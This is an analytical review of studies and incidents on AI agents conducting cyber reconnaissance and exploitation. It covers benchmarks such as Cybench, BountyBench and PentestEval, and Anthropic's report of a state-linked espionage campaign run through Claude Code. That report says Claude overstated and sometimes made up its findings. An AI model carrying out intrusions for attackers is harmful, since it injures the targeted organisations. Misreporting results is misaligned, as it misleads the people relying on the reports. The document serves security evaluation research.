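*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a description of a flaw helps an AI agent exploit it. The test used 15 flaws that were already public but that a system's owner might not yet have patched. When a GPT-4 agent had the public description of a flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

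The targets were the same both times, and Fang's team describe no other change to the agent. The drop therefore measures how much the agent lost by having to find the weakness for itself. They conclude that uncovering a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, but their figures support this only in part. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the correct vulnerability in 5 of the 15 cases. In the terms of the chain model:

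P(exploited) = P(found) × P(exploited, given found)

1/15 = 5/15 × 1/5

If the agent had exploited the five flaws it found as reliably as it exploited flaws described to it, it would have succeeded about four times instead of once. Having to find the flaws reduced its successes by a factor of 3, and failing to exploit the ones it found reduced them by a further factor of 4.3. These factors come from only a few cases, but they suggest that lacking a description hurt the agent more in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

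Perhaps the agent had recognised the kind of flaw without learning enough detail to exploit it. Fang and colleagues also noticed that it typically chose one type of weakness and kept trying it without going back to others. The agent took an average of 21 actions without the description and 24 with it, although it had more to do without it. They state that it found 55.6% of the flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended, but this figure is probably a mistake, because there were 11 such flaws and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%.

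Even if the figures are right, the comparison is an imperfect measure of reconnaissance. The agent knew which software to attack even without the description, so it never had to choose one machine out of forty. Its task was also harder than a real attacker's in one respect, because the flaws were public and an attacker who had identified the software and its version could have looked up the description. Having to find the flaw by probing is closer to vulnerability research than to reconnaissance.

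The description may also have led the agent to a public exploit. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them no more than a few lines long. The official vulnerability database linked to them, and the agent could search the web. GPT-4 failed when Rohlf gave it only the description of one flaw and no web search, because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

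Rohlf also objects that 15 flaws are a tiny sample of the thousands that appear every year, and that choosing flaws that were easy to reproduce may have made the results misleading. Nobody could check what the agent had done, because Fang and colleagues had released no code, prompts or outputs. They say that OpenAI asked them not to release the prompts to the public. Fang and colleagues can point out that GPT-4 exploited 9 of the 11 flaws published after its training data ended, so it had not just memorised them, but that does not answer the objection about web search. If Rohlf is right, the 87% mostly measures how well GPT-4 could look up and apply a published exploit, and its success rate fell to 7% because it had nothing to look up.

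A later test also suggests that these 15 flaws were unusually easy to exploit with a description. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o exploited at most 25% of a set of real web application flaws when given a description and at most 13% without one. The description roughly doubled their success rate, compared with a thirteenfold increase in Fang and colleagues' test.

In *Cybench*, guidance made almost no difference. Across eight models, the agents succeeded in 31 of 320 attempts without guiding questions (9.7%) and 35 of 320 with them (10.9%). Zhang and colleagues had given the unguided agents the files for each task, which could include the vulnerable program's source code, so the agents had much less to find. In further runs with two of the models, four agent designs and three attempts at each task, guidance raised the average success rate from about 16% to 20%.

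They also describe a case where better information does seem to have helped. GPT-4o could not identify the file that contained a certain flaw. The next question happened to include the file's name, and the model then captured the flag. This is close to the experiment of giving a weaker agent a better map, though one task can't show how often it would work.

Human help in *AutoPenBench* produced a much larger gain, but better reconnaissance can explain only a little of it. On the 11 targets with real flaws, help raised the share of applications that GPT-4o identified from 55% to 100%, and the number of completed attacks from one to eight. Working alone, the agent identified the application in six attacks and completed one of them. At that rate, it would have completed about two attacks if it had identified all 11 applications. The other six completed attacks probably came from help with the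 later steps, unless the targets it had failed to identify were unusually easy to exploit.

### Did finding go with breaking in?

Models that were better at reconnaissance mostly did better at the whole task too. Deng and colleagues' ranking of models was the same for enumeration as for whole machines. In the results Zhang and colleagues published for eight models, the correlation between the share of guided sub-tasks a model completed and the share of tasks it solved unguided is about 0.76. But their sub-tasks include exploitation as well as finding things, and a model that is better at everything will score higher on both measures. Neither study compared models of equal general ability, so neither can show that measuring reconnaissance adds information beyond a general capability score.

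In *Cybench*, OpenAI's o1-preview completed the largest share of sub-tasks, 46.8%, but solved only 10% of the tasks unguided, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 43.9% of the sub-tasks and solved 17.5% of the tasks. The time the fastest human team had needed was a more useful predictor of which tasks the agents could do. Between them, the unguided models solved 73% of the tasks that had taken that team 11 minutes or less, but none of the longer ones, which had taken up to almost 25 hours.

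Within a single model the link was weaker. In the *AutoPenBench* cryptography exercises, GPT-4o identified the weakness every time but never captured the flag, and its failed attempts reached 55% of the milestones on average. In network security it solved half of the exercises, but its failed attempts reached only 8% of the milestones. An evaluator who used these percentages to measure closeness to success would have ranked the two categories the wrong way round, although the network exercises had only three or four milestones each, which left little room for partial credit.

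Gioacchini and colleagues also repeated a harder exercise ten times. The agent exploited the weakness in four runs but detected it in only three, so either the scoring was wrong or the agent exploited the weakness at least once without recognising it. Their main scores come from one attempt at each target, so small differences between them mean little.

Human beginners also got stuck early. Wan and colleagues gave 31 Meta employees without security expertise an hour to attack a practice machine, and divided the attack into four phases, starting with reconnaissance. The novices completed 32 phases in total, or about one each. When they had an hour to attack a different machine with help from Llama 3, they completed 39, but the difference could easily be chance. None of them finished all four phases in either hour. The clearest apparent gain was in identifying a vulnerability, but this was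 not statistically significant either. One of the study's 31 experts said the model evaluated possible next steps well but "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt".

### The position at the end of 2024

The evidence suggested that models could do basic scanning before they could reliably complete whole attacks. In all three studies that scored scanning separately, models found machines and services more often than they completed an attack. The evidence on deeper reconnaissance was mixed. GPT-4o identified applications more often than it completed attacks on them, but the models in the 2023 study did worse at enumeration than at several kinds of break-in.

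The gap between reconnaissance and a full attack depended on what counted as reconnaissance. For GPT-4o working alone on real flaws, the gap was 91 percentage points between locating a target and completing the attack, but 46 points between identifying the application and completing the attack. For GPT-4 with a human carrying out its instructions, the gap between port scanning and completing whole machines was about 37 points. These gaps cannot be meaningfully averaged, because the targets, the human help and the scoring all differed. This problem continued after 2024. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers and concluded that assessment methods were often not comparable.

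The data also did not show how long models had been able to scan networks before they could carry out whole attacks. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the 2023 study, already scanned ports as well as GPT-4 and completed one easy machine. An alarm set to go off when a model could scan a network would therefore have gone off by the time the tests began. To measure the lead time, researchers would have needed to run the same tests on models too weak to scan.

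A low score could also be misleading. When Gioacchini and colleagues were choosing a model, o1-preview failed all five attempts at a simple exercise, mainly because its safeguards blocked the task. An evaluator who blamed the failures on a lack of skill could have missed a capable model.

There were some reasons to expect the gap to last. In *Cybench*, unguided agents solved no task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, although with guiding questions one agent solved a task that had taken just over two hours. Gioacchini and colleagues wrote that a fully autonomous agent was still far away. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of AI agents in cyberattacks, describes reconnaissance as depending mainly on perception and memory, and exploitation as needing reasoning, planning and tool coordination. This difference could explain a lasting gap. The explanation fits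 port scanning well enough, but it fits less well with the agents' failures to identify an application or connect one finding with another, which also look like failures of reasoning.

Other results suggested that the gap might close quickly, even without better models. GPT-4o completed 8 of the 11 attacks on real flaws when a person planned the steps. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, gave part of the planning to an agent that explored the target and decided which other agents to call on. On 14 real vulnerabilities that the agents did not know about in advance, the team of agents did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier designs. But none of these studies tested successive models on the same targets, so evaluators had no trend from which to estimate when agents would complete such attacks alone.

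## 2025: scoring AI models stage by stage along the attack chain

By the end of 2024, researchers had scored some steps of an attack separately, but their tests differed too much for anyone to compare the results. In 2025 several groups built tests around the stages of an attack. An evaluator looking for early warning would most want a series of models, each scored on both reconnaissance and whole attacks. None of these groups published such a series, but some measured how much a model gains from better information about its target.

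### What reconnaissance costs human attackers

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from how people already carry out attacks. Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks in more than 20 countries. The researchers combined these with records of major breaches and chose seven representative types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of network traffic, two kinds of code injection against websites, and attacks through flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

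They then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as phases that take at least 10% of the resources an attack needs, whether or not attackers often fail at them. Ten offensive security experts at Google studied 13 highly damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet and NotPetya, and estimated how many days a Google security expert of middling skill would need to repeat each phase without AI.

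Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in 7 of the 13 attacks. Only weaponisation, the preparation of the malicious code, was a bottleneck more often (9 attacks). On average, reconnaissance took 19% of the effort and weaponisation 36%. At the salary the researchers assumed, $500,000 a year, the reconnaissance cost $44,800, or about a month's pay. These averages appear to cover all 13 attacks, including those in which a phase took little effort, because the shares of all seven phases add up to about 100%.

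An AI that did all the reconnaissance would therefore save a skilled team about a fifth of its effort on attacks like these. Somebody without the skill for the other four-fifths still couldn't complete the attack. This is a good reason to measure how much reconnaissance a model can take over from capable attackers, but a weaker reason to expect reconnaissance to predict end-to-end capability. Rodriguez's team also picked attacks with exceptional impact, and ordinary criminals may spend their time differently.

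### Eleven challenges out of fifty

Pattern Labs, a company now called Irregular, supplied 50 challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. It had never published them, which reduced the risk that a model had learned the answers in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report a success rate for each of four skills. If each challenge counts towards only one skill, a single set of whole numbers fits all four rates, the 50 challenges and the 11 successes:

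| Skill | Success rate | Implied number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

On this reading, the reconnaissance score comes from one success in nine. The true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 48%, and one more success would have doubled the score. The difference between the reconnaissance and exploitation scores is far too small to be meaningful. These numbers would change if some challenges counted towards several skills, which is possible because the network simulations required reconnaissance, coding and other skills together. Either way, 50 challenges spread over four skills leave few for each.

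Gemini also had only 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn. A model exploring an unfamiliar network may use many of its turns before it finds anything, leaving few to act on what it finds. More turns would probably have helped with the simple syntax errors the researchers often saw, because a model can correct those, but less with the other common failure, in which the model kept trying small variations on a generic strategy. An evaluator who relied on this score could miss a dangerous model that needs 300 commands to succeed.

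Despite the low score, Rodriguez and colleagues write that AI models show significant potential in reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a compromised system), which they consider under-researched. Gemini's 40% for operational security supports the claim about evasion. For reconnaissance, their support comes from the cost estimates and the misuse records, in which attackers were already using AI to research targets and known flaws. A model that rarely finishes a reconnaissance challenge alone can still save an attacker time by collecting information under supervision, so the low score is compatible with their claim. But only the score measures autonomous skill, and it gives the claim little support. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a post announcing the framework, gives evasion and persistence as its examples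 of neglected areas and leaves out reconnaissance.

The results cannot show whether reconnaissance scores rise together with success at whole attacks, because Rodriguez's team reported on only one model.

### Where reconnaissance ends

The four skills closely match the categories in Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, the taxonomy the company uses for its own evaluations. The taxonomy lists five main skills: reconnaissance, building malware and tools, using tools, staying hidden, and gaining access through software flaws or deception. Irregular divides reconnaissance into public and internal. Public reconnaissance covers what an outsider can learn about an organisation and its network, including which leads look promising and which are dead ends. Internal reconnaissance covers what an intruder should collect once inside, and what that information reveals about the rest of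 the network.

In April 2025 Irregular added the ability to identify known vulnerabilities and classed it under gaining access. This ability includes working out which version of a program a machine is running and whether that version is vulnerable. On the real flaws in *AutoPenBench*, GPT-4o failed most often at a similar task, identifying the vulnerable application. A tester using Irregular's categories might record that as a failure to gain access, while another tester would record it as poor reconnaissance. Two reconnaissance scores for the same model could differ for this reason alone.

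Irregular leaves planning, reasoning and orchestration out of the taxonomy because they are not unique to cybersecurity, although it says that weakness in them often hurts AI systems' performance. It also leaves out general coding ability, partly because it sees no clear place to draw the line and partly because other evaluators already test coding.

The exclusion makes some sense for early warning, because a reconnaissance score that reflects less general ability is more likely to give a developer information that a coding benchmark doesn't. But an attacker has to connect the stages, so a model that scores well on every skill in the taxonomy might still be unable to carry out an attack. Planning is also hard to exclude in practice, since a model needs some of it to finish almost any reconnaissance challenge. Irregular says it still monitors planning in its evaluations.

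Reconnaissance is also easy to overlook in academic research because it is grouped into larger categories. Nie and colleagues survey 100 papers and sort the work of security agents into eleven kinds of task. Their outline of the field mentions reconnaissance as one of several things a penetration-testing agent may have to do, along with choosing tools and adapting to failed attempts. The number of papers on penetration testing would therefore greatly overstate how many examined reconnaissance closely. As a rough indication of benchmark coverage, Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks for their risk models and used only two, neither of which scores reconnaissance separately.

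### Giving a model a better list of weaknesses

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) came closest to scoring every stage. The researchers divided penetration testing into six stages and built 346 tasks around 12 vulnerable web systems. However, they did not score the stage they equate with reconnaissance. Instead, a fixed set of tools scanned each system, and every model received the same results.

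The scored stage closest to the scan is weakness gathering, in which the model uses the scan to search for vulnerabilities and other weaknesses the system may have. It then removes the weaknesses that don't apply, ranks the rest by how useful they would be for the next step, writes an exploit and corrects any errors. Yang's team gave the model experts' answers to the previous stage at each stage so that an early mistake wouldn't affect later scores.

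They scored weakness gathering by comparing the model's list with the experts' list:

score = weaknesses on both lists ÷ weaknesses on either list

Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, averaged 0.29. They often found flaws in the framework a system was built on but missed flaws in the application itself. On average, 26% of the exploits they wrote worked.

Models that gathered weaknesses well did not reliably write better exploits. The correlation between the two scores is only about 0.2. Claude 3.7 had the best lists, with a score of 0.41, but shared the lowest rate of working exploits, 11%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.14 for its lists and 40% for its exploits. Some of the exploit figures must be wrong, because Qwen-Max's command-line exploits are reported to have run without syntax errors 1% of the time but achieved their purpose 95% of the time. The figures for exploits written as Python scripts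 don't have this problem, and the correlation using them is still only about 0.25. Nine models are too few to rule out a stronger link, but these results give no reason to assume that a model's skills at different stages rise together.

Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to giving a weak agent a better map. They ran GPT-4o through the stages in order, three times on each system, and counted how often it completed the attack. They then replaced its answers at one stage after another with the experts' answers.

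| Expert answers supplied | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| List of weaknesses | 50% |
| List of weaknesses, filtered | 53% |
| List of weaknesses, filtered and ranked | 67% |

The model and the targets stayed the same, so this is much better evidence of causation than a correlation between scores. With 36 attempts in each row, the experts' list of weaknesses added about seven completed attacks. The paper also reports how many systems GPT-4o beat in every run and how many in only some. Those counts imply at least 56%, 58% and 72% for the last three rows, so one set of figures contains a mistake, but the gains are large in both sets.

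How much of the gain comes from reconnaissance depends on what counts as reconnaissance. At the highest level of the rubric in *SoK*, an agent ranks the likely lines of attack. If reconnaissance includes that ranking, expert reconnaissance raised GPT-4o's success from 31% to 67%. If it ends with the list of weaknesses, success rose to 50%. If it means only the scan, the experiment doesn't measure its effect, because every run used the same scan.

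The models also showed the least judgement when ranking weaknesses. Their rankings matched the experts' no better than a ranking by standard severity ratings, which don't account for the particular system. They tended to assess each weakness by itself, without accounting for the fact that an attacker would have to use one before another became useful. When Yang's team gave the models the goal of each step, their average ranking score doubled from 0.25 to 0.50.

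The experts' lists probably helped with more than reconnaissance, though. Each entry was supposed to include a sample showing how to exploit the weakness, so the lists may have helped GPT-4o with the exploit as well. Fang and colleagues' comparison of results with and without descriptions of the flaws had a similar problem. Yang's team also tested expert rankings only together with expert lists, so it is unclear how much the rankings would have helped GPT-4o with its own poor lists.

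The list score could be a weak predictor of the outcome, as two of the systems show. On one, GPT-4o completed the attack in all three runs even though its list scored only 0.05. Partway through, the system revealed some of its own code, where GPT-4o found the weakness it needed. On the other, GPT-4o's list scored 0.97, but it completed the attack in at most two of three runs. The score gives credit for every weakness on the experts' list, while an attacker needs only a few that work together. It also measures only what the model gathered at the start, although attackers keep exploring during the attack.

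The whole-attack results are weak evidence about GPT-4o by itself, because they depended heavily on the software around it. GPT-4o completed 3% of the attacks in PentestAgent and 6% in VulnBot, two autonomous agents designed for penetration testing, despite starting from the same scan. Yang's team also used GPT-4o for every whole-attack test, so they could not test whether models with better lists complete more attacks.

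### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared different models on 40 flaws from 25 real software projects, whose owners had paid rewards for reports of these flaws. In the Detect task, an agent had to find a flaw in the project without being told what it was. In the Exploit task, it received a full description of one flaw and had to exploit it. Each agent had three attempts. The custom agents in the table all used the researchers' own software with different models.

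| Agent | Detect | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 5% | 67.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 40% |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% |

The rankings differ considerably, and the correlation between the two columns is about 0.15. GPT-4.1 found nothing but exploited more than half of the flaws it was told about. It's unclear from these scores whether the two skills improve together, because the best agent found only five flaws and most found one or two. Refusals, which don't measure skill, also affected some scores. OpenAI's Codex agents refused 11% to 14% of the time.

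The same model could also score very differently at detection depending on the agent it ran in. With o3, Codex CLI found five flaws and the custom agent found none. An evaluator who had tested only the custom agent would have concluded that o3 could not find these flaws.

The Detect score measured both finding a flaw and exploiting it, because the agent had to prove its find by submitting an exploit that worked on the vulnerable version of the software and failed on a repaired one. A model that recognised a flaw but couldn't exploit it would get no credit. Exploit in effect tested only the second step, so dividing the Detect score by the Exploit score gives an estimate of how often an agent found a flaw.

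If each agent could exploit the flaws it found as often as those described to it, Codex CLI with o3 found about 26% of the flaws (12.5 ÷ 47.5) and the custom agent with Claude 3.7 found about 7%. By this estimate, finding flaws held both agents back more than exploiting them did, but in Fang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 had more trouble exploiting flaws than recognising them. The estimate is rough, since the description also made exploitation easier, and flaws that are easy to find may be easy to exploit. Still, the two tests suggest that the bottleneck isn't always in the same place.

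When Zhang and colleagues told agents only the general class of weakness, the total value of the rewards for flaws they found rose from $9,700 to $18,705, counting a flaw once for each agent that found it. The agents could read the projects' source code throughout, so the hint helped them search code rather than map an unfamiliar network.

*CVE-Bench* is closer to reconnaissance in this respect, because its agents had to explore running web applications without the source code. But it scores only the final result, so it has no reconnaissance score to compare with the overall one. Based on the agents' logs, the paper lists insufficient exploration among the common reasons for failure. It also suggests that the agent design borrowed from *Cybench* did badly because it suited puzzles with a clear target.

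A description of the flaw did not always help. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, did better over five attempts without one, because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. In one case it had a description of a flaw in one part of a payroll system but got in through the login form instead. A test that measures only whether the agent found a particular flaw would miss this kind of successful exploration.

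The description may have nearly doubled the agents' success or hardly changed it, because the reported figures conflict. The results section of *CVE-Bench* gives the best success rate with a description as 25%, about double the rate without one, but its introduction gives it as 13%. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on improving security agents, lists the original best results as 10% and 12.5%. It uses a corrected version of the benchmark because an audit found problems with how the original measured success.

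### From benchmark scores to steps of an attack

Evaluators who lack a direct measurement can ask experts to estimate the link between a benchmark and a real attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) did this for a single step of an attack. Murray's team, which included several researchers from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack, with yearly harm in each calculated as:

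harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray's team chose tasks of increasing difficulty from *Cybench* and *BountyBench*. Experts then estimated each quantity, assuming that attackers had an AI able to solve a given task and all the easier ones. Nine human experts did this for the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight models, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

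In the models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The steps that contributed most to higher chances of success included gaining initial access, running malicious code and moving to other machines. Reconnaissance was not among them, but some of the models fixed its success rate at 100%, so its absence is not evidence that it didn't matter. The models also cannot show whether a reconnaissance score correlates with success at whole attacks, because they include no such score and their figure for the whole attack is calculated from estimated steps, not observed.

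They do suggest another way reconnaissance could be dangerous. Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase in risk, and one reason the simulated experts gave was that AI could already collect and process information about the people attackers target. An attacker who can research more people can attack more of them, and doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected harm even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. An evaluator who measured only how often a model completes an attack would miss this added harm.

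Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. For the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks. One of the nine human experts gave the same estimates for one quantity no matter how hard the benchmark tasks the AI could solve.

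## 2025 and 2026: reconnaissance by AI agents on real networks

The benchmarks of 2023 to 2025 used only targets that were built or chosen because they had a weakness. The evidence on how agents perform against targets that may have no weakness comes from attackers who misused commercial models and from organisations that let agents attack their own systems.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

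Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases.

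| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped systems and looked for weaknesses on several targets at once | Gave little guidance |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to sensitive systems |
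| Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote all the documentation | Nothing reported |

Google's misuse records had already shown attackers using AI to research their targets, but in this campaign Claude examined the targets' systems itself. It catalogued hundreds of services, and in one network the group broke into, it mapped the whole internal structure and picked out the valuable systems, such as databases.

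Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Claude had the most autonomy in collecting data, long after the first reconnaissance. Anthropic reports that the operators did less of the work as the attack went on, which suggests that the later stages weren't much harder for Claude than reconnaissance. However, Claude reached those stages only in the few networks where the break-in had worked, so its autonomy there doesn't show how often it could get that far.

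The estimate of 80% to 90% also leaves out the work people did to build the software that ran the campaign. This software tracked each attack and managed the move from one phase to the next. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described building it as the hardest part. Klein also said that after Claude listed a target's systems, it did not start testing them until a person had reviewed the list.

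People therefore stepped in between reconnaissance and attack, the point that matters most for an early warning indicator. The campaign is good evidence that Claude could do reconnaissance and many of the later steps, but much weaker evidence that it could have moved from reconnaissance to those steps on its own. It does not show that Claude could carry out an entire attack alone.

Claude's reconnaissance was also unreliable. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Scoring reconnaissance by the number of findings an agent reported would have counted these errors as successes.

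Anthropic does not say how many of the 30 targets Claude mapped thoroughly, or how many the operators dropped after reading its results, so it is unclear how often good reconnaissance led to a break-in. CyberScoop greatly overstates the success rate by reporting that the group breached at least 30 organisations, which was the number targeted.

Other security experts wanted more evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that outsiders had little to check and that existing tools could already do what Anthropic described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, noted that outsiders didn't know how often people had intervened or which tasks AI had sped up. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared technical evidence privately, and estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. These objections are more about how much AI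 contributed than about whether Claude did the reconnaissance, but nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases do not show how common such attacks are.

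### Why counting techniques misses the danger

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It uses MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which divides each tactic, such as Reconnaissance or Discovery, into specific techniques. It also gives each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the user posed, 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and 30 for the actual or potential impact.

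The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, and at least one technique from 13 of the 14 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk users had a similar range, and several low-risk users had used more than 30 techniques. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, which means that the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in the score.

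Guru and colleagues conclude that the group was unusual because it had an agent connect the techniques, act on its findings and decide what to examine next. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so a list of the techniques used in an attack would look the same whether an agent had moved from one to the next or a person had asked for help with each on a different day.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Agents A and B each pass any one of the five stages of an attack 90% of the time when tested on it separately. To complete an attack, an agent must also make four transitions, each time choosing a sensible next step from what it has just learned. Agent A manages each transition 50% of the time, and agent B 95% of the time.

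Agent A: 0.9^5 × 0.5^4 ≈ 4%

Agent B: 0.9^5 × 0.95^4 ≈ 48%

An indicator that added up separate skills would give both agents the same score, although B completes about 13 times as many attacks. A reconnaissance test would have the same problem if it ended when the agent submitted its map. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* similarly recommends testing the model, its tools and the software that coordinates them as one system, because each step of the espionage campaign looked like ordinary security work.

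The mapping is only indirect evidence of what models can do, though. All 832 users had access to Claude, so much of the variation in risk must come from what they wanted to do with it and what they built around it.

Some techniques were better signs of risk than the total. The best was lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others. The 54 users who got help with it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. The riskiest users also relied heavily on exploring networks and accounts from the inside. Requests involving account discovery rose by 8.9% between the first and second halves of the year, while those for developing malware and other tools fell by 12%. Over the same period, the share of users with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33% to 56%, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of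 the increase.

Exploration inside a network may therefore be a more useful warning than scanning from outside. But the association is partly built into the score, because the score awards points for impact and someone already inside a victim's network can do more damage. Guru's team found that leaving out users' technical sophistication hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't remove the effect of the points for impact. Lateral movement also comes too late to give much warning, because the attacker has already broken in. And since every account in the sample was malicious, the data can't show how many legitimate users an alarm based on any of these techniques would flag.

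### AISI searches its own cloud platform

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, had several of them look for weaknesses in its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports on a two-week search of a copy of the institute's cloud research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but held no real data.

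AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, so the agents were exploring from the inside. Their task was to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. Nobody had planted a weakness or knew whether the information could be reached, which makes this closer to open-ended reconnaissance than a capture-the-flag task is.

One model found a path of five independent steps using under £150 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The path would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. These figures leave out staff time, and AISI does not report how often agents failed to find the path, so £150 is not the average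 cost of finding one.

AISI tried three methods. In the simplest, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible weaknesses. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some were trade-offs the engineers had made on purpose. The method was the quickest to set up but took the most human time overall, because experienced engineers had to sort through the results.

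The other two methods let the model interact with the running system, either as an autonomous agent or with a security researcher approving each action. Both uncovered the weakness behind the five-step path. The model could test its ideas, and AISI found the results more conclusive. A reconnaissance test that only requires a list of suspected weaknesses would reward the first method's noisy output unless somebody checked every entry.

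AISI gives no scores for the models but reports that they had different strengths and all found something worth fixing. The most capable models also chained several flaws and reached data they had no permission to see. If AISI had scored the models only on finding a real weakness, every one would have passed, and the scores would not have shown this difference.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

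*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger target, the computer science networks of a research university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Staff and students kept using the networks during the tests. Ten professionals, paid $2,000 each, competed with six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers had built. The study assessed up to ten hours of the professionals' work.

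In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models working in parallel, and a separate component checks their findings before submission. One version ran entirely on GPT-5. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the tasks and a mix of models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, as supervisors. Participants earned points for each valid weakness based on its severity and how difficult it was to find and exploit, with a small deduction if they had not exploited it.

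| Place out of 15 | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

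Three agents are missing from the ranking because they found nothing. Two refused the task, and the third, Incalmo, got stuck early in its reconnaissance because it had to follow a rigid plan.

Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and that some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Both claims are correct, but they are about different versions. The version that beat nine professionals came second overall and cost $59 an hour, while the one that cost $18 came seventh and beat five. These costs cover only the use of the models and exclude the time of the team member who watched the agents throughout.

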